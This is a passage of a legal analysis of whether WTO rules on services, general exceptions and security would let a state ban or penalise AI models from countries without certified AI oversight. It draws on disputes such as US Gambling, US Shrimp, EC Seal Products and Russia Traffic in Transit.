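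The Appellate Body took "no view" on whether services from cooperative and non-cooperative countries were "like". In a later dispute, a market state can cite the appeal report to insist that a panel examine its evidence about oversight, but not as proof that such evidence is enough.

The next step in a discrimination claim is to decide whether the foreign supplier receives less favourable treatment. The panel had considered regulatory reasons here too, but the Appellate Body held that the only test is whether the measure worsens the conditions of competition for the foreign supplier. Tucker, in *How to Disappear a Panel Report* (2016), quotes the Appellate Body's remark that if Panama had established likeness, the panel's preliminary findings on this point would have been enough for a breach. A government's reasons for regulating must therefore enter the case either through likeness, where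 they count only if they affect competition, or through an exception.

Argentina never appealed the finding that its list was arbitrary. The reversal made that finding moot because there was no longer a breach to excuse. But the Appellate Body did not reject the reasoning, and a future panel could adopt it.

### A sound result for weak reasons?

Delimatsis and Hoekman agree with the Appellate Body's result but not its reasoning. In their view, Argentina was mainly trying to stop its own taxpayers from evading its law, so the Appellate Body should have decided the case under Article XIV. They also argue that making likeness depend on countries' regulatory regimes will cause confusion and more litigation.

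I̶t is a serious objection because likeness is all or nothing.

If two services are unlike, a panel never asks whether the penalty was necessary or whether the government applied it fairly, so even a list as inconsistent as Argentina's could survive a challenge. But the ruling is narrower than the criticism suggests, because the Appellate Body required the panel to examine Argentina's evidence and did not hold that a difference in regulation makes services unlike.

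Delimatsis and Hoekman also regret that the case did not settle how much weight international standards deserve. This question matters for AI because certification would rest on such standards. The market state would have a somewhat stronger argument than Argentina, which invoked international standards but compiled its own list.

### Does a lack of oversight make an AI service different?

The host state would first invoke the shortcut, arguing that Measure A distinguishes only by country. The market state would answer that it distinguishes between systems of oversight. Panama had a good reply to this kind of argument. It said that a law that discriminates by origin always has some reason behind it, and that the reason does not change what the law does. The Appellate Body noted the point without deciding it. Panama's reply seems persuasive against Measure A, because a host-state firm can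 do nothing to change how the market state treats it.

Even if the host state is right about this, the market state can try to show that oversight affects competition. Panels usually consider four criteria that the Appellate Body adapted from cases about goods: the services' characteristics, their uses, their official classification and customers' preferences. Panels can also consider other factors.

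In the invented case, most of this evidence favours the host state. Its model does the same work as certified models and would probably have the same classification. Businesses in the market state already subscribe to it even though they could buy from certified firms. The market state could offer evidence that hospitals or banks refuse to use uncertified models, or that insurers charge more to cover them. But if they do so only because the market state's regulations require it, the argument is circular, since a government could make foreign services unlike by regulating against them. The Appellate Body acknowledged that domestic regulation may shape customers' preferences, but it did not say how far such preferences can count as evidence that services are unlike.

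Evidence that a model is dangerous would help the market state more than evidence that it lacked oversight. In *EC – Asbestos*, the Appellate Body treated the cancer risk from asbestos fibres as relevant to whether they were like safer substitutes, and that risk came from the fibres themselves. A lack of oversight gives the market state a reason to suspect that the model is dangerous but does not show that it is.

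Argentina had an argument that fits some AI havens better. According to Tucker, it argued that banks in tax havens were selling secrecy, which made their service different from that of a regulated Argentine bank. An AI firm might similarly advertise that its model will do things that certified models must refuse. For customers who want that, a certified model is a poor substitute. But most customers want a model to draft contracts or manage a warehouse, and for them the services compete.

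The host state also replies more broadly that if this difference in regulation defeats the duty of non-discrimination, almost any difference could. Countries have different privacy laws, labour laws and tax rates, and any of these can affect a supplier's costs or reputation. The requirement to prove an effect on competition limits the problem, but not by much if small effects are enough. The host state could add that Article VII of the GATS, which lets members recognise some countries' certificates and not others', would have little purpose if lacking a certificate already made a service "unlike" one that has it.

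A panel would probably find that the services are "like" for most commercial uses. The market state would then have to defend Measures A and C under an exception. It could make the same points about oversight there, but it would also have to justify the penalty it chose.

### Rules about how a product was made

The market state might instead object to how the host state's AI was made, because it was trained without a licence. Trade lawyers distinguish between production methods that change the final product and those that leave no trace in it. A method that changes the product can affect its properties and therefore its likeness to other products, while one that leaves no trace matters to likeness only if it affects something else, such as what customers are willing to buy.

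Training a model without a licence may or may not affect how the model behaves. If the licence would have required the developer to remove dangerous capabilities, the unlicensed model may behave differently from a licensed one. But if the developer took the same precautions and had no regulator to approve them, the two models could be identical. A rule based on the missing licence treats both cases the same way.

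This is a particular problem for Measure B. The robots have the same uses and customs classification whether or not a regulator supervised the developer of their software, and the software may work equally well. The market state's best argument is that Measure B does not depend on the robot's origin, since it would also exclude third-country robots that ran the host state's software. That might defeat the presumption of likeness, but the host state could still prove likeness from the robots' properties and uses. The wooden chair designed with the host state's model is an even clearer case, because nothing about the chair would show how it was designed.

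The production-method argument is more likely to succeed under the GATS, which refers to like "services and service suppliers". The GATT's non-discrimination rules refer only to like products. Argentina stressed this difference, arguing that the characteristics of a service are often inseparable from those of its supplier. The Appellate Body agreed that both are relevant, though their weight depends on the case. A firm's training practices and supervision could therefore count directly in deciding likeness under Measure A, but only indirectly under Measure B.

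### Listing countries or testing models

Measure D avoids much of this difficulty because it distinguishes models by their behaviour. If a model fails because it helps users carry out cyberattacks, the market state can point to a characteristic that distinguishes it from models that pass. The host state also cannot rely on the presumption of likeness, since the test does not mention origin.

Measure D carries some legal risk, however. A failing model and a passing one may still compete for the same customers, so a panel could find them "like". If the test then excluded mostly host-state models, the Appellate Body's strict view of less favourable treatment would prevent the panel from considering the market state's safety reasons at that stage. The market state would then need an exception for Measure D too, although it could much more easily explain why it drew the line where it did.

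A country list shuts out careful firms in uncertified countries and admits careless firms in certified ones. A good test of the model itself would avoid both mistakes, but it covers only the version that the regulator examined. An online model may pass in March and behave differently after an update in April, and a home regulator with continuing access to the developer is more likely to notice the change.

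A compromise would be to exclude uncertified countries by default but let individual firms qualify. Argentina's revised reinsurance rule partly did this. It let a company from a non-cooperative country seek approval if the company's home supervisor had signed an information-sharing memorandum with Argentina's supervisor. The company still depended on its home authorities, and the panel found a breach. The market state could go further by letting the host-state firm submit directly to inspection by a certified country's regulator. Measure A would then no longer depend only on origin, though the firm could still complain that it faced an inspection abroad that competitors from certified countries did not.

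### The EU's "countries of cybersecurity concern"

China and the EU are already in a similar dispute over country lists. On January 20, 2026, the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would let it designate "countries of cybersecurity concern". It could then treat suppliers with ties to those countries as high-risk and exclude them from critical infrastructure. The proposal named no country, as Agence Europe's *Revision of Cybersecurity Act already drawing criticism from China and Huawei* notes, but most observers assumed China was the target. The restrictions would cover 18 sectors, including energy and transport, according to Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026).

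At the WTO's Council for Trade in Services on June 4, 2026, China asked the EU to delete or substantially amend the provisions. It argued that "non-technical risks" were an arbitrary basis for designating a country, and that the draft amounted to disguised industrial protection and violated the GATS and the EU's own commitments. These arguments come from Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), a Chinese state media report that includes no EU reply. Raising a concern in the Council does not start a dispute or lead to a ruling.

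The EU's general case for the revision is that heavy reliance on Chinese equipment, especially Huawei's, exposes its infrastructure to espionage and sabotage. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) explains that the Commission wants to consider the risk of foreign interference in supply chains as well as technical flaws. This reasonably answers the complaint about non-technical risks, since a technical inspection cannot establish what a foreign government might later order a supplier to do, but it does not answer the complaint about discrimination.

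In July a Chinese trade promotion body asked the EU to replace country-specific provisions with technology-neutral, "performance-oriented" ones (Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026)). In the invented case, this would mean replacing Measure A with Measure D. Within the EU, the Dutch justice minister told parliament in June that the government was concerned about the power to designate entire countries, partly because the criteria were not clear enough.

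By the end of November, EU governments had reportedly abandoned the country category. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that the governments feared economic retaliation from Beijing. They would keep the power to ban equipment from individual high-risk companies, and would consider risks from non-EU countries when assessing particular sectors. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the change. The Parliament must also agree to the revision before it becomes law, so the category could return.

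Replacing the country list with a company list would make the EU's position easier to defend, but would not remove the legal risk. The GATS prohibits discrimination in practice as well as in the text of a law. If regulators labeled companies high-risk mainly because of their home government, and nearly all of those companies were Chinese, China could still bring a claim. It would have to prove from the evidence that "like" services or suppliers were treated unequally, which is harder than pointing to a list of countries.

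## Could a ban be defended on grounds of safety, public order or morals?

The general exceptions in the GATT and the GATS excuse measures that serve a listed aim. The two lists overlap but are not identical.

| Aim | Goods (GATT Article XX) | Services (GATS Article XIV) | Link the measure must have to the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting public morals | Yes | Yes | Necessary |
| Maintaining public order | No | Yes | Necessary, and only against a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society |
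| Protecting human, animal or plant life or health | Yes | Yes | Necessary |
| Securing compliance with laws that themselves respect the treaty | Yes | Yes, including laws on safety | Necessary |
| Conserving exhaustible natural resources | Yes | No | "Relating to" conservation |

A defence has two stages, and the defending state bears the burden of proof at both. It must first show that its measure pursues a listed aim and has the required link to that aim. It must then show that the measure satisfies the chapeau, which forbids applying it in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries in like conditions, or a disguised restriction on trade. A ban can therefore pass the first stage and still fail because of an exemption or the way officials enforce it.

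For most aims, the measure must be necessary to achieve the aim. This means it must be much closer to indispensable than to merely helpful, though it need not be indispensable. Adjudicators start with the importance of the interest, then weigh how much the measure contributes to its aim and how much it restricts trade. They also compare it with any less restrictive alternative that the complaining state proposes. An alternative does not count if it exists only in theory, would be prohibitively expensive or technically very difficult, or would give less protection than the defending state has chosen.

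### The US ban on online gambling

In the WTO's *United States* (2005), usually called *US – Gambling*, the Appellate Body ruled on a dispute much like the hypothetical one. Firms in Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean state, took online bets from customers in the United States, where federal law prohibited the business. Antigua first challenged the "total prohibition" as a whole, but it had to identify particular laws, and it made a sufficient case against only three federal statutes.

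The United States had promised full access for "other recreational services (except sporting)" and argued that "sporting" included gambling. The panel consulted 13 dictionary definitions and disagreed. The Appellate Body thought the panel's approach too mechanical, because some dictionaries do give the word that meaning, but it reached the same result from the negotiating history. The US schedule followed the WTO's list of sectors almost word for word, and that list was based on a United Nations catalogue that puts gambling under "other recreational services", separately from sporting services.

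The United States also argued that the market access rule prohibits numerical quotas, and that its laws contained no numbers. The Appellate Body answered that zero is a quantity. The negotiators' 1993 guidelines had given nationality requirements for suppliers as an example of a limit "equivalent to zero quota".

The United States had lost both arguments, so it needed an exception. It said its laws protected the public from organised crime, money laundering, fraud, and underage and compulsive gambling. The panel defined public morals as a community's standards of right and wrong conduct, and public order as the preservation of society's fundamental interests. The Appellate Body agreed that the American concerns qualified.

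The panel had nevertheless found the laws unnecessary because the United States had refused Antigua's invitation to negotiate. The Appellate Body reversed this finding because the outcome of negotiations is uncertain and so cannot be compared with an existing law. It relied instead on the panel's evidence that remote betting is fast and anonymous, that people do it alone, and that new operators can easily enter the market. Since Antigua had not identified a workable alternative, the Appellate Body held that the laws were necessary.

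The market state could say much the same about an AI model that anyone can reach from a web browser. But the United States never argued that foreign betting was worse than domestic betting. Its three statutes prohibited remote betting regardless of who supplied it, so the WTO Appellate Body saw no need for evidence about Antigua's industry. Measure A applies only to suppliers from uncertified countries, so the market state would need evidence that their models are more dangerous than the ones it allows.

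The American defence failed under the chapeau because the United States did not prove its claim that it treated domestic and foreign firms alike. Antigua named four American firms that took remote bets without being prosecuted under the three statutes, and contrasted them with an Antiguan operator who had been convicted in the United States. The Appellate Body found these cases too few to show a pattern. The Interstate Horseracing Act was a bigger problem for the United States, because its text appeared to let American firms take bets on horse races by telephone or online. The United States replied that this civil statute could not implicitly repeal criminal laws. The panel was not persuaded, and the Appellate Body upheld its finding.

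The Appellate Body did not decide whether the Act really permitted such betting. The United States bore the burden of proof, so doubt on this point was enough for its defence to fail. It had also argued only that its measures did not discriminate, without arguing in the alternative that any discrimination was justified. The market state should prepare that alternative argument, since Measure A discriminates openly.

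A state that loses in this way can keep its ban if it removes the exemption. The United States changed none of its laws and told the WTO in 2006 that it already complied, because the Justice Department had confirmed to Congress that the criminal statutes covered horse racing too. Antigua disputed this, and in May 2006 the two governments agreed on procedures for deciding the question, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*. A compliance panel ruled against the United States in March 2007, and Antigua later won permission to retaliate.

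### The case that AI restrictions would pass

In the legal appendix to their certification proposal, Trager and colleagues argue that import and export controls on uncertified AI would probably pass the necessity test. Given the range of risks from AI, they think it safe to assume that the interest being protected is important enough, and that its importance would help justify a severe restriction. How much the controls would contribute to protecting that interest, and what alternatives are available, would depend on how states designed the controls. But because the controls would follow internationally agreed standards, based on a shared view of the aims and costs, they would probably be necessary "as long as they are effective at mitigating risks from AI".

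That last condition is important because the host state would dispute, among other things, whether a market ban is effective. The appendix also mentions the chapeau but doesn't apply it to a ban that depends on a country's certificate. A state can win on necessity and still lose under the chapeau, as the United States did in *US – Gambling*.

The book chapter *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2021) makes a similar argument about sanctions on states that use AI to violate fundamental rights or threaten other countries' security. It relies on the public morals exception and on *EC – Seal Products*, where the panel examined whether a concern existed in a society and whether it fell within public morals as that society defined them. Almost every society cares about rights and security, so the chapter concludes that the exception could cover AI sanctions if they are also necessary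 and satisfy the chapeau.

The same reasoning could apply to a dangerous model from an AI haven. Panels give governments wide latitude to define their own morals. But in January 2026 a WTO panel rejected a public morals defence without reaching the question of whether the measure was necessary, and its reasons would make some of the market state's measures harder to defend.

### The clean-energy credits ruling

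Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, clean-energy projects in the United States could earn a tax-credit bonus of ten percentage points if all their structural steel and iron, and a rising share of their manufactured parts, were American. When China complained, the United States did not contest that the bonus broke WTO rules. It relied entirely on the public morals exception for goods, claiming that the bonus protected Americans from Chinese conduct that included forced labour, theft, unfair competition and coercion.

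In *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, Galbraith and Wu (2026) explain that the panel had to choose between two tests for whether a measure is "to protect public morals". A measure meets the lenient test if it is "not incapable of" protecting them. Under the stricter test, a panel examines the law's text, history, design and expected operation to determine its actual purpose. The panel chose the stricter test, but a later panel might not, because the Appellate Body had used the lenient wording in *Colombia – Textiles* (2016).

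The panel accepted that Americans have moral objections to forced labour and theft, but found that the United States had not established public morals broad enough to cover the alleged unfair competition and coercion. China had shown that the United States itself pursued dominance in energy, semiconductors and AI through subsidies and executive orders. Zhou, in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, infers that a government cannot adopt measures similar to those it condemns as immoral. That inference may be too broad, because in *EC – Seal Products* the Appellate Body rejected an argument that the EU had to address similar animal-welfare concerns in the same way. The American conduct was relevant because it cast doubt on whether the alleged moral norm existed.

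The defence failed even for the morals that the panel accepted, because the bonus did not look like a response to them. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) notes that the panel read remarks by the commerce and treasury secretaries and by senators, and found that none had described the law in moral terms. They had talked about energy security, supply chains and manufacturing. The design of the bonus also weakened the defence. A project built with Chinese steel still received the basic credit, while steel from countries that shared the American objections did not qualify for the bonus. Even at the strictest threshold, up to 45% of a project's manufactured components could come from China.

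The United States appealed the report in February 2026 to the non-functioning Appellate Body, so the report did not become binding. The host state could still cite its reasoning.

Measure C is the most vulnerable to this reasoning, because customers may keep using the host state's model if they pay the surcharge, and paying it does not make the model safer. The market state could fairly reply that governments tax cigarettes to protect health without banning them. But a cigarette tax normally applies to every brand, while Measure C applies only to AI from uncertified countries.

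The ruling also makes the lawmaking record important. If ministers promote Measure A as a way to help domestic AI firms, the host state will quote them, and later explanations may not outweigh those statements. Naidu recounts that the panel in *Colombia – Textiles* gave little weight to official statements about money laundering that Colombia made after the dispute began.

### Choosing an aim

Zhou reports that the clean-energy panel did not regard concerns labelled economic or security as moral concerns. This weakens the 2021 chapter's suggestion that national security could be defended as a matter of public morals. It also gives the market state a reason to name the danger that actually worries it. Tucker, whom Naidu quotes, similarly criticises the American defence, arguing that the exceptions for health or natural resources would have been more plausible, but that the Trump administration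 did not want to defend its predecessor's climate policy.

The exception for life and health is the natural defense for a ban on a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, or on robots that might injure warehouse workers. The market state would need evidence of a risk, but not a scientific consensus. In *EC – Asbestos*, the Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists.

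Public order is a better fit for a model that helps criminals attack banks or hospital computers. But the threat must be genuine and sufficiently serious, and in the invented case nobody has yet traced any harm to the model. The market state would have to argue that comparable models have these abilities and that there was no regulator who might have found them in this one. It could not use this exception for Measure B, because the list of exceptions for goods does not include public order.

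A morals defence needs less technical evidence. The Appellate Body said in *EC – Seal Products* that methods for assessing health risks are of little use in identifying a public moral. The market state might argue that its people think it wrong to release powerful AI without supervision. That argument would be more credible if its own law had punished unsupervised development for years before the dispute.

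The market state might also invoke the exception for compliance with laws, which under the GATS includes safety laws. It could argue that Measure A enforces its domestic requirement that frontier models come from licensed developers. But the law being enforced must itself comply with the GATS, and a requirement that foreign developers can meet only if their government has a certificate has much the same problem as Measure A. Six of Argentina's tax rules passed the necessity test under this exception but failed under the chapeau.

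### Would a ban reduce the danger?

In *US – Gambling*, the panel readily found that a complete ban on remote betting "must contribute, at least to some extent" to its aims. That ban mostly protected the gamblers themselves. Measure A would similarly protect the model's users from its dangers. For example, if the model gives bad medical advice, keeping it out of the market state protects patients there.

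The worst dangers do not depend on where the model is sold. Trager and colleagues point out that someone could release a biological or chemical agent far from where an AI system designed it. Measure A would not stop a person in a third country from using the host state's model to attack the market state. It would help only indirectly, by reducing the firm's sales until the firm or its government changed its practices.

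A panel could accept an indirect contribution. In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007), a dispute over an import ban that Brazil defended on health grounds, the Appellate Body said that a government can show by evidence or reasoning that a measure is apt to make a material contribution to its objective, without proving an immediate, measurable effect. The market state would need to explain why losing access to its customers would lead the host state to change its policy. That effect is implausible if only one small market closes, but much more plausible if every certified country closes its market at once, as the certification plan intends.

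Measure B shows the limits of the argument. If the software in a warehouse robot is unreliable, keeping out the robot protects workers directly. The wider version of the ban also covers the wooden chair, and keeping out the chair makes no customer safer. The market state would have to defend the ban on the chair purely as economic pressure.

Measure A is also harder to defend if the firm has published its model's weights, because it would stop subscriptions to the firm's own service but leave existing copies on computers throughout the market state. Criminals could keep running those copies after law-abiding businesses had lost their supplier. The market state can answer that an imperfect law can still be useful, and that most hospitals and banks would obey this one. That answer is convincing if the risk is mistakes in ordinary business use, but much less so if it is deliberate misuse.

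The weights also create a gap like the one for horse racing. A cloud company in the market state could download the model and sell access to it. Measure A would allow this because it covers services from uncertified countries and the cloud company is a domestic supplier, yet the host-state firm could not sell the same model. The market state would have to ban the model itself, whoever ran it, or explain why the danger disappears when a domestic company sells the service.

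### Would testing be enough?

If the host state proposes Measure D as the alternative to Measure A, the market state could reply that tests miss hidden behaviour and that models change after passing them, so testing would not provide the level of protection it wants. The Appellate Body accepts that governments choose this level themselves. In *EC – Asbestos*, it allowed France to aim for a complete halt to the spread of asbestos-related health risks.

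The market state cannot define its aim as "no AI from uncertified countries", because then no alternative to the ban could achieve it. A panel would ask what the certificate is supposed to protect people from. If the answer is cyberattacks, the panel would compare the country ban with a test of whether an AI system can carry them out.

The market state's domestic practice also affects its defense. In *Korea – Various Measures on Beef* (2001), the Appellate Body reasoned that if a government uses ordinary, lawful enforcement against similar conduct elsewhere, a similar measure may well be available in the disputed case. If domestic regulators approve frontier models mainly on the basis of safety tests, the market state will struggle to argue that such tests cannot be trusted for a foreign model. Its case is stronger if domestic regulators also visit the developer, read its training records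 and can order changes after release, because testing the finished model does not provide that access or control.

The host state could then propose something between Measures A and D, such as a safety test combined with inspections of the firm by a certified country's regulator. The market state would probably find this alternative the hardest to reject. But if the host state refused to admit inspectors, the alternative would exist only in theory, and Measure A would be easier to defend.

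Under *US – Gambling*, the host state cannot argue that negotiations were an alternative to the ban. Whether the market state tried to negotiate can still matter under the chapeau.

### Careful firms in uncertified countries

*US – Shrimp* concerned an American ban on shrimp from uncertified countries. The United States required its own shrimp boats to use devices that let sea turtles escape from the nets, and it certified only countries with a comparable programme. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban, and the United States invoked the exception for exhaustible natural resources.

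The Appellate Body rejected the idea that a state can never use this kind of condition. It observed that many measures covered by the general exceptions make market access depend, to some degree, on whether exporting countries adopt a policy chosen by the importing country. The market state may therefore hope that Measure A will persuade the host state to regulate its developers, provided that the regulation's purpose is a listed aim.

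The American ban met the terms of the natural resources exception but failed under the chapeau. The United States demanded essentially the same programme as its own without asking whether another would suit local conditions equally well. It negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the four complainants. When it refused certification, it gave governments no formal hearing and no written reasons. It also excluded shrimp caught with the approved devices if the boats came from an uncertified country.

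Under Measure A, a careful AI firm in the host state is in the same position as those boats. The market state could answer that an inspector can look at a net, but nobody can easily verify how a firm trained a model in a country without a regulator. This real difference does not justify refusing to consider a firm that volunteers for inspection.

The United States fixed its shrimp rules while keeping certification. It began accepting foreign programmes comparable in effectiveness, and admitting shrimp from boats that used the devices even if their country had no certificate. In 2001, the Appellate Body upheld the new system against a complaint by Malaysia. It also held that the United States had to make serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate an agreement on turtles, but did not have to reach one.

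The market state could change Measure A in similar ways. It could accept any form of oversight that is as effective as the international standard, give the host state a hearing and written reasons, and let individual firms qualify on their own. Firms could do so through direct monitoring, which Trager and colleagues mention as an option. These changes would make the ban easier to defend, but they would also reduce the pressure it puts on the host state.

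### Exemptions for allies and domestic developers

The EU's ban on seal products failed because of its exceptions. Canada and Norway challenged the ban, which the EU had adopted because many Europeans considered the killing of seals cruel. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. But the EU admitted products from hunts by Inuit communities, even though those hunts could cause the same suffering.

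The Appellate Body held that the EU had failed to reconcile the exception for Inuit hunts with its aim of protecting seals, though it did not object to concern for the Inuit as such. The criteria were also so vague that hunts that were in fact commercial might qualify, and the EU had done more to help Inuit in Greenland use the exception than Inuit in Canada.

If the market state exempts an uncertified ally from Measure A because the ally hosts a military base, the defence would probably fail, because the exemption has nothing to do with AI safety. In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres*, Brazil had exempted its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, after a Mercosur tribunal ruled against it. The Appellate Body found the discrimination arbitrary because the reason for it was unrelated to health. The market state could exempt an ally whose regulator already does everything the certificate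 requires with less legal risk, but it would then have to examine the host state's regulator on the same terms.

Smaller favours, such as helping an ally with its application or giving it an extra year to qualify, also carry some risk because the host state can ask for the same. The treatment of Greenland in the seal case shows that a panel may look at how a government administers its exceptions as well as how it writes them.

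The market state would also weaken its defence if it exempted domestic models released before the standards took effect, including one with the same dangerous abilities as the host state's model. This would do more damage than the Horseracing Act did to the United States' defence, because in that case it was unclear whether the exemption existed. The market state might argue that withdrawing a model on which thousands of businesses depend would be too disruptive, but businesses also depend on the host state's model.

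The market state can best defend the distinction by arguing that conditions in the two countries differ. The chapeau prohibits arbitrary discrimination between countries in like conditions, and a country with an active AI regulator is arguably not in the same condition as one without. *EC – Seal Products* confirms that only conditions relevant to the measure's aim count, and that the defending state must prove the difference. The argument could justify quicker approval for supervised models, but not an exemption for a domestic model that the regulator has never examined.

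Measure D avoids most of these difficulties if every developer takes the same test. It would have them if domestic firms could test their own models while foreign firms had to wait six months for a government laboratory.

### What an international standard adds

Basing the ban on an international standard would strengthen the defence. The panel in *EC – Seal Products* considered recommendations from international organisations when it decided whether Europe's concern was moral. A standard on frontier AI could similarly support the claim that the danger is serious and that the market state did not invent it for the dispute. It would also help answer the accusation of disguised protectionism, particularly if countries without large AI firms had helped write it.

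A standard on how governments should supervise AI developers is good evidence that supervision is useful, but weaker evidence that every model developed without it is too dangerous to sell. The market state would have a stronger case if the body that issued the standard had also compared country bans with testing and inspection and explained why only a ban would work. Even then, the panel would have to make its own objective assessment of whether the ban was necessary.

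Who wrote the standard also matters. Trager and colleagues discuss a club of aligned countries that would set its own rules, which would be faster to create but less legitimate among outsiders. Under *US – Shrimp*, the market state's defense would be weaker if the club had never seriously invited the host state to take part. A standard negotiated in an open forum would support that defense much better, even if the host state had attended and then refused to sign.

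Under the stronger version of the certification plan, the market state might argue to the panel that it would lose its certificate if it chose a milder measure. The host state would reply that the market state had accepted this restriction voluntarily, in an agreement the host state never consented to. *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* supports the host state, since Brazil's duty to obey the Mercosur tribunal did not excuse its discrimination. The certification agreement could avoid this problem by letting members admit individual firms that pass an inspection.

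## What did the Russia–Traffic in Transit panel decide?

The security exception appears to require much less of the market state than the general exceptions do. It is in GATT Article XXI for goods and, in similar form, in GATS Article XIV *bis* for services. For decades governments invoked Article XXI only occasionally, and no WTO panel interpreted it until April 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia.

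### The wording of Article XXI

Paragraph (a) of Article XXI lets a state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would be contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (b) lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, provided that the action falls into one of three categories:

- it relates to fissionable (nuclear) materials or the materials from which they come;
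- it relates to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment;
- the state takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Paragraph (c), on duties under the United Nations Charter, played no part in the case.

The disputed words in Article XXI(b) are "which it considers". Under the general exceptions, a panel decides whether a measure is necessary. Article XXI(b) gives at least part of that decision to the state, but does not make clear how much. The state might judge only whether its action is necessary, or also what its essential security interests are, or even whether an emergency exists. If it judges all three, the exception is entirely self-judging, and a panel can only record that the state has invoked it.

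Article XXI also lacks the chapeau of the general exceptions, under which the American defences in the gambling and shrimp disputes failed. Its absence is a considerable advantage for a state that penalizes some countries and spares others. (Confusingly, the panel used the word "chapeau" for the opening words of paragraph (b).)

### Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian transit

Relations between Ukraine and Russia deteriorated sharply after Ukraine's government changed in February 2014. The new government sought economic integration with the EU instead of joining the Eurasian Economic Union, Russia's customs union with several neighbours. Russia annexed Crimea, fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine, and the EU, the United States and others imposed sanctions on Russia. In August 2014, Russia responded by banning many food imports from them. When the trade part of Ukraine's agreement with the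 EU took provisional effect on January 1, 2016, Russia suspended its free trade agreement with Ukraine and extended the food bans to Ukrainian goods.

Ukraine complained about the treatment of goods that only passed through Russia, mostly on their way to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. The WTO's *Russia* (2019), usually called *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, describes three restrictions.

| Start | What Russia did |
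|---|---|
| November 2014 | Stopped plant and animal products covered by its food bans from crossing Russia by way of Belarus, and required them to enter through designated Russian checkpoints |
| January 2016 | Required road and rail cargo from Ukraine to Kazakhstan, and later to the Kyrgyz Republic, to enter Russia from Belarus, with identification seals and registration cards |
| July 2016 | Banned transit to those two countries of goods covered by the food bans and of all goods subject to an import duty above zero, unless the destination government requested an exemption and Russia granted it |

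Ukraine argued that these restrictions violated GATT Article V, which guarantees freedom of transit, and Russia's duties on publishing and administering trade rules. Russia did not contest the substance of these claims. It said that an emergency had arisen in 2014 and that it had acted to protect its essential security interests. It argued that the panel had no jurisdiction to examine either statement and should only record that Russia had invoked Article XXI.

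The United States, a third party, also opposed review, but for a somewhat different reason. It accepted that WTO members had validly established the panel, but called the dispute "non-justiciable" because, it argued, no legal criteria exist for judging what a state considers essential to its security. The USTR's *U.S. Third Party Oral Statement* (2018) adds that a panel can "address" a treaty provision without making findings on it, as panels do whenever they leave unnecessary claims undecided. Most other governments that made arguments thought the panel could review at least part of Russia's defence.

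### Why the panel could review the defence

The panel first considered whether it had jurisdiction. International tribunals have inherent power to decide whether a case falls within their jurisdiction (paragraph 7.53), and the WTO's dispute rules contain no special procedure for Article XXI (paragraphs 7.54–7.56). Russia's objection therefore depended on the meaning of Article XXI(b).

The panel conceded that the grammar allowed Russia's reading, but rejected it mainly on logical grounds (paragraph 7.65). The three categories in paragraph (b) limit when a state may use the exception, and they would limit very little if the state alone could decide whether its action fell within them.

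The panel also thought that an outsider can establish the facts that the categories concern (paragraphs 7.69–7.71). A panel can determine whether a war exists and whether a state acted during it. An emergency in international relations is harder to define, but the phrase "war or other emergency" makes war one example of such an emergency, so the panel treated both as objective facts.

The panel found further support in the purpose of the WTO agreements, which is partly to make trade rules secure and predictable. A state's obligations would not be secure if it could escape them by a mere declaration (paragraph 7.79). The panel surveyed how governments had used Article XXI since the 1940s, but found no common understanding of it (paragraph 7.80). It concluded that an action must objectively fall within one of the three categories (paragraphs 7.82 and 7.101).

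### The negotiations of 1946 and 1947

The panel then turned to the negotiating history (paragraphs 7.83–7.100). The text of Article XXI comes from the draft charter of the International Trade Organization, which was never established. A draft from early 1947 listed security alongside public morals and health, under a common rule against arbitrary discrimination. Later that year, the negotiators moved the security clauses to a separate article without that rule.

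Members of the US delegation, which proposed the new text, disagreed about who should judge a security claim. For this history, the panel relied on a historian's study of the delegation's July 1947 minutes. Some members wanted each state to interpret the exception for itself, while others feared that foreign governments would abuse that power. One delegate thought it "far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to make national security an easy excuse for breaking it. One proposed wording would have let the state judge both whether its action was necessary and whether it related to a listed subject. The delegation voted instead for a text that let the state judge only necessity.

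At a meeting on July 24, 1947, the Dutch delegate asked what counted as an emergency in international relations, and suggested that a country might cite some still-unsigned peace treaties as one to protect its farmers. The US delegate answered that the drafters had been thinking mainly of the period before the United States entered the Second World War, when it already strictly controlled trade. The delegate added that the exception had to allow real security measures without letting governments use security as a cover for commercial ones (paragraphs 7.92–7.93).

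*Separating the Political from the Economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) adds evidence from American archives that the panel did not discuss. An earlier draft of the exception referred to an "imminent threat of war". American officials changed this to "international emergency" because they did not want a trade treaty to publicise preparations for war. They later chose "emergency in international relations" to make clear that an economic emergency would not qualify.

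This history supports the panel's view of what an emergency is more clearly than its view of who decides. Internal papers show what American officials intended, but other governments had not seen those papers when they accepted the text.

The negotiators openly discussed whether use of the exception could be reviewed, but the record is ambiguous. When the Australian delegate asked whether the new article would remain subject to the charter's dispute provisions, the US delegate said it would. But he added that nobody could claim a state acting under the exception was violating the charter, although a state harmed by the action could seek "redress of some kind".

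The panel took this exchange as support for review. The delegate was describing an action that was "not in conflict with the terms" of the exception, which suggests that an action could conflict with those terms, and somebody would then have to decide whether it did. This weighs against a reading that supporters of the American position today could offer, that the exchange promised only a non-violation complaint, in which a state seeks redress for a lawful measure.

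### What counts as an emergency

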